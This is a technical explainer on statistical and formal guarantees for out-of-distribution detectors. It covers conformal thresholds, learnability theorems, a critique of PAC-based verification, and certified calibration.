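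*A Gentle Introduction to Conformal Prediction and Distribution-Free Uncertainty Quantification* (Angelopoulos and Bates, 2021) explains how to calibrate a threshold for sets of possible labels, and the same procedure works for detectors. An engineer sets aside n ID inputs that were not used in training and computes a score for each, where a higher score means a stranger input. If the detector has an OOD logit, the score can be the logit gap with its sign reversed. The engineer sorts the scores from smallest to largest and takes the one in position (n + 1)(1 − α), rounded up, as the threshold, where α is the target false-alarm rate. The detector then flags every new input that scores above the threshold.

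With 1,000 held-out scores and a target of 5%, (n + 1)(1 − α) is 950.95, so the threshold is the 951st smallest score.

### The proof by ranks

The guarantee assumes only that the held-out inputs and the new input are exchangeable, meaning that reordering them does not change their joint distribution. Independent draws from the same distribution satisfy this assumption.

If no two scores are equal, the new score and the 1,000 held-out ones can be ranked from lowest to highest. Exchangeability makes every order equally likely, so the new score is equally likely to have any rank from 1 to 1,001. The detector flags the new input only if at least 951 held-out scores are below the new score, which means a rank of 952 or higher. There are 50 such ranks, so the probability of a false alarm is 50/1,001, or about 4.995%. Ties can only lower this probability, because at most 50 of the 1,001 scores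 can have at least 951 others strictly below them.

Without the "+ 1" in the formula, the threshold would be the 950th smallest score, which gives a false-alarm probability of 51/1,001, just above the 5% target. Guaranteeing 5% also requires at least 19 held-out inputs, unless the detector flags nothing. With only 18, a new genuine input exceeds even the highest held-out score with probability 1/19, or 5.3%.

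The proof assumes nothing about the network, the score or the shape of the distribution, but it does require exchangeability, which is the assumption most likely to fail in practice. Hodge and colleagues list several causes of shifts in the data: a sensor mounting that degrades and vibrates, more fog than the designers anticipated, and biased sampling where data are dangerous to collect. If a vibrating camera makes genuine images score higher than before, the false-alarm rate can rise far above 5%. Reusing training images as held-out data also breaks the assumption, since the network may give them lower scores than new images. A thousand consecutive frames from one drive are also not exchangeable with a frame from another drive, even on the same road.

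### One held-out sample instead of the average

The 4.995% figure is an average over all the held-out samples the engineer might have drawn. Bates, Candès and colleagues (2021) point out in *Testing for Outliers with Conformal p-values* that this average may not satisfy someone who has a single expensive data set and will use it for years.

For one fixed sample, the acceptance rate is the share of the ID distribution that scores at or below the threshold. If the scores are continuous and the inputs independent, replacing each score by the share of the distribution below it turns the scores into uniform random numbers between 0 and 1. The 951st smallest of 1,000 such numbers follows a known distribution, Beta(951, 50), with a mean of 0.950 and a standard deviation of about 0.007. The actual false-alarm rate therefore usually lies between 3.6% and 6.4%, and it exceeds 5% for about 48% of held-out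 samples. (*Universal distribution of the empirical coverage in split conformal prediction* (2023) rounds the second parameter up, which would give 51. The two parameters must sum to 1,001, and the derivation in *Conformal Prediction for Distribution-to-Distribution Regression* (2026) gives 50.)

The false alarm rate varies more in a finite batch of new inputs, because ordinary chance adds to the uncertainty in the threshold. Among the next 1,000 genuine inputs, the number of false alarms averages 50 with a standard deviation of 9.7.

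An engineer who wants more certainty can raise the threshold. Vovk (2012), in *Conditional validity of inductive conformal predictors*, gives an exact condition for choosing it, based on the binomial distribution. With 1,000 held-out inputs, setting the threshold at the 960th smallest score keeps the false-alarm rate at or below 5% for more than 90% of held-out samples. The average rate then falls to 4.1%, so the detector accepts slightly more inputs, including outliers. Vovk's simpler formula subtracts √(ln(1/δ)/(2n)) from the target rate, where n is the number of held-out inputs and δ is the permitted probability of exceeding the target, here 10%. This lowers the target from 5% to 1.6% and moves the threshold to the 985th score, which is higher than necessary.

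Researchers have applied such corrections to OOD detectors. *Multiple Testing Framework for Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2022) proves a limit on false alarms that holds with high probability for the held-out sample actually used, and tests it with CIFAR-10 and SVHN as the ID data. *Score Combining for Contrastive OOD Detection* (2025) finds a suitable threshold by binary search. Bates and colleagues go further and limit the false-alarm rate at all thresholds at once. They give each input a p-value of (k + 1)/(n + 1), where n is the number of held-out inputs and k is the number of those at least as strange as the input. With 1,000 held-out inputs and a 10% chance that an unlucky sample breaks the guarantee, their correction raises a p-value of 0.025 to 0.038. *Out-of-Distribution Detection Should Use Conformal Prediction (and Vice-versa?)* (2024) compares three finite-sample corrections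 and finds that one based on simulation is the tightest.

Testing many inputs against the same held-out sample makes their p-values dependent, because an unlucky sample affects all the tests together. Fisher's method, a standard way to combine p-values, assumes independence. Bates and colleagues show that if there are three times as many new inputs as held-out ones, and both numbers are large, using Fisher's method to test for "no outliers in this batch" at the 5% level raises a false alarm 20.5% of the time. The Benjamini–Hochberg procedure, which limits the expected share of false alarms among the flagged inputs, remains valid on average. *Structure-Adaptive Conformal Inference for Large-Scale Out-of-Distribution Testing* (2026) extends this work with p-value thresholds that vary between inputs, and still relies on exchangeability.

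A detector can meet its overall target for false rejections while rejecting some classes far more often than others. If a rare traffic sign makes up 4% of the ID data, a detector can reject every example of it and still meet a 5% target. Vovk addresses this by setting a separate threshold for each class from held-out inputs of that class. The detector accepts an input if it passes the test for at least one class, so it rejects an ID input only if the input fails the test for its own class. For every class, this happens at most 5% of the time, provided that each class has at least 19 held-out examples.

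This kind of guarantee cannot be narrowed to single inputs. Vovk proves that if a classifier has a 95% guarantee for each individual input, whatever the distribution, its prediction set must include each label, right or wrong, with at least 95% probability. The exception is inputs that have a positive probability of recurring exactly. *PAC-style Bounds on the Conditional Validity of Conformal Predictors* (2026) mentions that guarantees for groups or classes can get around part of this result.

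### What a false-alarm limit leaves open

Angelopoulos and Bates point out that the conformal guarantee holds for any score, but its usefulness depends on the score. If a detector ignores its input and outputs a random number as the score, its conformal threshold is still valid and rejects 5% of genuine inputs, as guaranteed, but it also accepts 95% of outliers. A detector that had learned to score outliers as the most familiar inputs would meet the same false-alarm limit and accept nearly all outliers.

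A conformal threshold therefore gives a statistical version of claim B, that every input in the reference region gets high confidence. The guarantee covers about 95% of the inputs the source produces, rather than every input in a region, so it needs no reference region. It does not help establish claim A, that confidence is high only in the reference region.

The same ranking argument, applied to a held-out sample of outliers, can limit how many further outliers from the same source the detector accepts. There is no sample to rank against for outliers of an unknown kind, which raises the question of whether any learning method could offer a guarantee for them.

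### When detection of unknown outliers can be learned

Fang, Li and colleagues (2022), in *Is Out-of-Distribution Detection Learnable?*, study algorithms trained only on labelled ID data. They define a detection problem by its ID distribution, its OOD distribution and the share of test inputs that are OOD. Detection is learnable over a family of problems if a single algorithm's performance approaches that of the best detector in its model class as the training data grow, at a rate that holds for every problem in the family.

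Fang and colleagues' first impossibility result concerns overlap between ID inputs and outliers. Suppose ID inputs are spread evenly over [0, 2] and outliers over [1, 3], and a share a of the test inputs are outliers. A detector that accepts the shared interval [1, 2] wrongly accepts half the outliers, so its error rate is a/2. One that rejects the interval has an error rate of (1 − a)/2. Accepting is better when a is below one half and rejecting is better when it is above, but the training data contain no information about a. An algorithm would need zero error on ID inputs to match the best detector when outliers are very rare, and zero error on outliers to match it when they are very common, and the overlap makes it impossible to achieve both. They prove that no algorithm succeeds over the family of all problems, unless its model class contains only one way of dividing inputs into accepted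 and rejected.

The second result is that detection is still not learnable over the family of all problems in which ID inputs and outliers never overlap, if the model class meets three conditions. For every input, some model in the class must reject it. There must be no upper limit on the number of inputs that a model in the class can accept. The class must also have a finite VC dimension, which is the largest number of points that its models can divide into accepted and rejected in every possible way.

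For example, suppose a detector accepts only the inputs in a single interval. If the ID inputs are 0 and 2, which occur equally often, and the only outlier is 1, then any interval that contains both ID inputs also contains the outlier. The detector must either accept the outlier or reject half the ID inputs, and the better choice again depends on the unknown share of outliers.

Ordinary neural networks meet the three conditions when their inputs are real numbers. Fang and colleagues consider the case where the ID and OOD distributions do not overlap. They show that, for fully connected ReLU networks and for detectors that threshold the softmax or energy score of such a network, some architecture makes detection learnable if and only if the number of possible inputs is finite. Digital images meet this condition, but the result is of little practical use for them. With one ID class, the model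 class would have to include almost every way of dividing all possible CIFAR-10 images into accepted and rejected.

Detection is learnable in narrower families. With finitely many ID distributions and a bounded input space, it is learnable exactly when a single model can be nearly optimal on both the ID data and all the outlier distributions that could accompany them. It is also learnable if some model makes no errors, the model class is not too rich, the input space has finite size, and the density of an equal mixture of ID inputs and outliers lies between two positive limits. These limits ensure that the training data eventually reach every part of the ID region and that outliers cannot concentrate in a tiny region the detector has missed.

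The most intuitive case where detection can be guaranteed is when every outlier is at least some minimum distance from all ID inputs. If the input space is also closed and bounded and the ID classes are learnable, a nearest-neighbour detector succeeds with enough training data. Nearly every ID input will then have a training point close to it, while all outliers will be further away. Fang and colleagues give telling digits from textures as an example. They leave open whether detection can be guaranteed when outliers resemble the ID data, such as CIFAR-100 images for a CIFAR-10 detector.

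In *On the Learnability of Out-of-distribution Detection*, Fang, Li and Liu (2024) extend the theory to common evaluation metrics and again find impossibility results whose conditions may not hold in practice. In *A Closer Look at the Learnability of Out-of-Distribution (OOD) Detection*, Garov and Chaudhuri (2025) consider the earlier theory highly pessimistic. They distinguish uniform learnability, which requires one rate for all problems, from the weaker non-uniform learnability, and show that several negative results become positive under the weaker definition.

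These theorems do not rule out a proof of claim A. They concern what an algorithm can learn from ID data across many possible distributions, whereas claim A concerns one trained network and an explicitly specified reference region. The region supplies information that the training data lack. If claim A holds, the detector rejects every outlier outside the region, whatever its distribution. The proof does not cover outliers inside the region, which are the overlap case.

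### Sampling from a generative model

Prashant and Easwaran (2022), in *PAC-Based Formal Verification for Out-of-Distribution Data Detection*, aim to limit how often a detector accepts outliers. A "probably approximately correct" (PAC) guarantee means that, with probability at least 1 − δ, the error rate is at most ε. Their detector uses a variational autoencoder, a generative network that compresses each image into a short latent code and learns a probability distribution over these codes.

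Prashant and Easwaran trained their detector on 1,600 images of one road segment in CARLA, a driving simulator, in dry and bright conditions. Rain, low brightness and other road segments counted as out-of-distribution. The detector represents each image by a latent code of 16 numbers. They used 200 of the training images to estimate how densely genuine codes fill each part of the latent space, and set the threshold at the fifth-lowest density among these 200 images. If an input's code falls in a sparser place, the detector treats the input as matching no known class and rejects it.

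The verification step draws N codes from the autoencoder's learned distribution and counts the number r that the detector rejects. With L = ln(1/δ) and β = 0.0275, the significance level of the threshold, the bound is

ε = (r(1 − β) + L + √(L² + 2r(1 − β)L)) / N,

or 1 if this is larger. Prashant and Easwaran assume that the calibration data are exchangeable, that deployment data follow the training distribution, and that the data contain regularities which the network can learn. In one run with a million samples and δ = 10⁻⁶, the detector rejected 43,235 codes, or 4.32%, and the reported bound was 4.33%. In 500 further trials for each of four values of δ, the observed rate exceeded the bound less often than δ allows, for example in 0.8% of trials at δ = 0.1.

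These results do not support the stated aim, because the method can bound only the false-alarm rate on the autoencoder's own samples. The codes come from the learned ID distribution, so a rejected code is a false alarm, and the calculation includes no outliers. A detector that accepted everything would have r = 0 and miss every outlier, yet with 10,000 samples and δ = 10⁻⁶ the formula would give it a bound of 0.28%. The false-alarm rate on the autoencoder's samples matches the rate on real images only if the learned distribution matches the distribution of real images.

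The factor 1 − β is also a mistake for that purpose. Prashant and Easwaran justify it by assuming that a share β of the rejections are errors, but β is the share of genuine inputs that the detector rejects. In the run with a million samples, the printed formula gives 4.31%, slightly below the observed rate. Without the factor it gives 4.43%, a sensible upper limit. Another weakness is that the autoencoder had already seen the calibration images in training. *Guaranteeing Out-Of-Distribution Detection in Deep RL via Transition Estimation* (2025) cites this work and pursues guaranteed detection for reinforcement learning agents.

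### Probabilities inside the specification

The property to be verified can also be probabilistic. Such a specification limits the probability of an output, for example when random noise disturbs the input, and the limit must hold for every input in a set. Berrada and colleagues (2021) work on verifying specifications of this kind.

The one-dimensional detector from earlier, with the logit gap 1 − 2·| |x| − 1 |, illustrates the difference. At a threshold of 0, it accepts inputs whose absolute value is between 0.5 and 1.5. Suppose the true input lies anywhere in [−0.4, 0.4] and a sensor adds noise spread evenly over [−0.2, 0.2]. The detector accepts some of the resulting readings, so an ordinary proof that it rejects them all fails. But the worst case is a true input of 0.4 or −0.4, where a quarter of the readings fall in the accepted region. The detector therefore satisfies the specification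 that, for every true input in this range, it accepts at most 25% of readings. If the engineer knew only that the noise had mean zero and a standard deviation of at most 0.02, Chebyshev's inequality would limit the probability of acceptance to 4% for every such noise distribution.

Emde and colleagues certify calibration, the agreement between stated confidence and observed frequency, when an adversary may change the inputs. Proving that the predicted class stays the same is not enough, because the adversary can change the confidence without changing the class. For example, a network that classifies eight of ten images correctly, with a stated confidence of 0.8 on each, is perfectly calibrated on those images. If small changes to the images can move each confidence anywhere between 0.6 and 0.9, an adversary can lower it to 0.6 on the eight correctly classified images and raise it to 0.9 on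 the two misclassified ones. Accuracy is then 1 among the images at 0.6 and 0 among those at 0.9, so the average gap between confidence and accuracy rises from 0 to 0.5.

The Brier score is the mean squared difference between the confidence and the outcome (1 if right, 0 if wrong). It is easier to bound because it is an average over images, so one can compute the worst case for each image separately. In the example, it rises from 0.16 to at most 0.29. The gap between confidence and accuracy is harder to bound, because it groups images of similar confidence, and changing one image can alter two groups. A certificate for either measure covers only labelled images and small changes to them, so it doesn't show where else in the input space the network is confident.

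### The guarantees side by side

The guarantees differ in what is left to chance, in what they cover and in what they take for granted:

| Guarantee | What is random | What it covers | What it assumes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Region-wide proof of claim A | Nothing | Every input in the domain outside the reference region | A suitable reference region |
| Certificate around one outlier | Nothing | Every image within the radius | Changes stay within the radius |
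| RF-ProVe | Inputs drawn evenly from a box | Nearly all of the box's volume | Fresh, independent samples |
| Conformal threshold, on average | Held-out sample and new input | Share of ID inputs rejected | Exchangeability |
| Conformal threshold, one held-out sample | Held-out sample | This detector's false-alarm rate, with probability 1 − δ | Independent draws from one source |
| Prashant and Easwaran | Codes drawn from a generative model | Rejection rate on that model's samples | The model matches the ID data |
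| Probabilistic specification | Noise | Every input in a set, up to a stated probability | A description of the noise |
| Certified statistical calibration | Nothing, for a fixed set of test images | Average calibration on those images after small changes | Correct labels, and changes within the radius |

RF-ProVe limits the volume that exceptions fill, not how often they occur. They may fill only 0.5% of a box and still include most of the inputs that occur in practice, if those inputs are concentrated in one corner. The conformal guarantee limits frequency on inputs from the ID source, so it does not cover any region where that source produces no inputs, however large.

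### A conformal threshold in a region-wide proof

The two kinds of guarantee can share a threshold. Suppose the held-out scores are logit gaps with the sign reversed, and the 951st smallest is q. The detector then accepts an input exactly when its logit gap is at least −q. For INVPROP, this changes only the constant in the output constraint, which becomes −q − gap ≤ 0. If the resulting over-approximation lies inside the reference region, the detector is certain to reject every input outside the region, and it rejects at most 5% of genuine inputs on average over held-out samples. Calibrating the gap directly also avoids converting a probability threshold into a gap.

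In the one-dimensional example, let the reference region be [−1.6, −0.4] ∪ [0.4, 1.6]. If q is −0.2, the detector accepts inputs with a gap of at least 0.2, which form the set [−1.4, −0.6] ∪ [0.6, 1.4]. Claim A then holds. If genuine inputs score worse and q is 0.6, the accepted set grows to [−1.8, −0.2] ∪ [0.2, 1.8] and claim A fails. The engineer then has to improve the detector, justify a larger region or tolerate more false alarms.

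Alternatively, the verifier first looks for the lowest gap threshold at which it can prove claim A, and the engineer then counts how many held-out inputs fall below it. Because this threshold does not depend on the held-out data, an ordinary binomial bound applies. If 30 of 1,000 genuine inputs fall below the threshold, the false-alarm rate is under 3.9% with 90% confidence. An engineer who adjusts the threshold after looking at the held-out scores needs either a fresh sample or the bound from Bates and colleagues that holds for all thresholds at once.

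Raising the gap threshold only shrinks the accepted set, so recalibration requires a new proof of claim A only if it lowers the threshold below the verified one. If fog or a worn sensor changes the inputs, the false-alarm limit is no longer guaranteed until someone collects new held-out data, but the proof of claim A remains valid.
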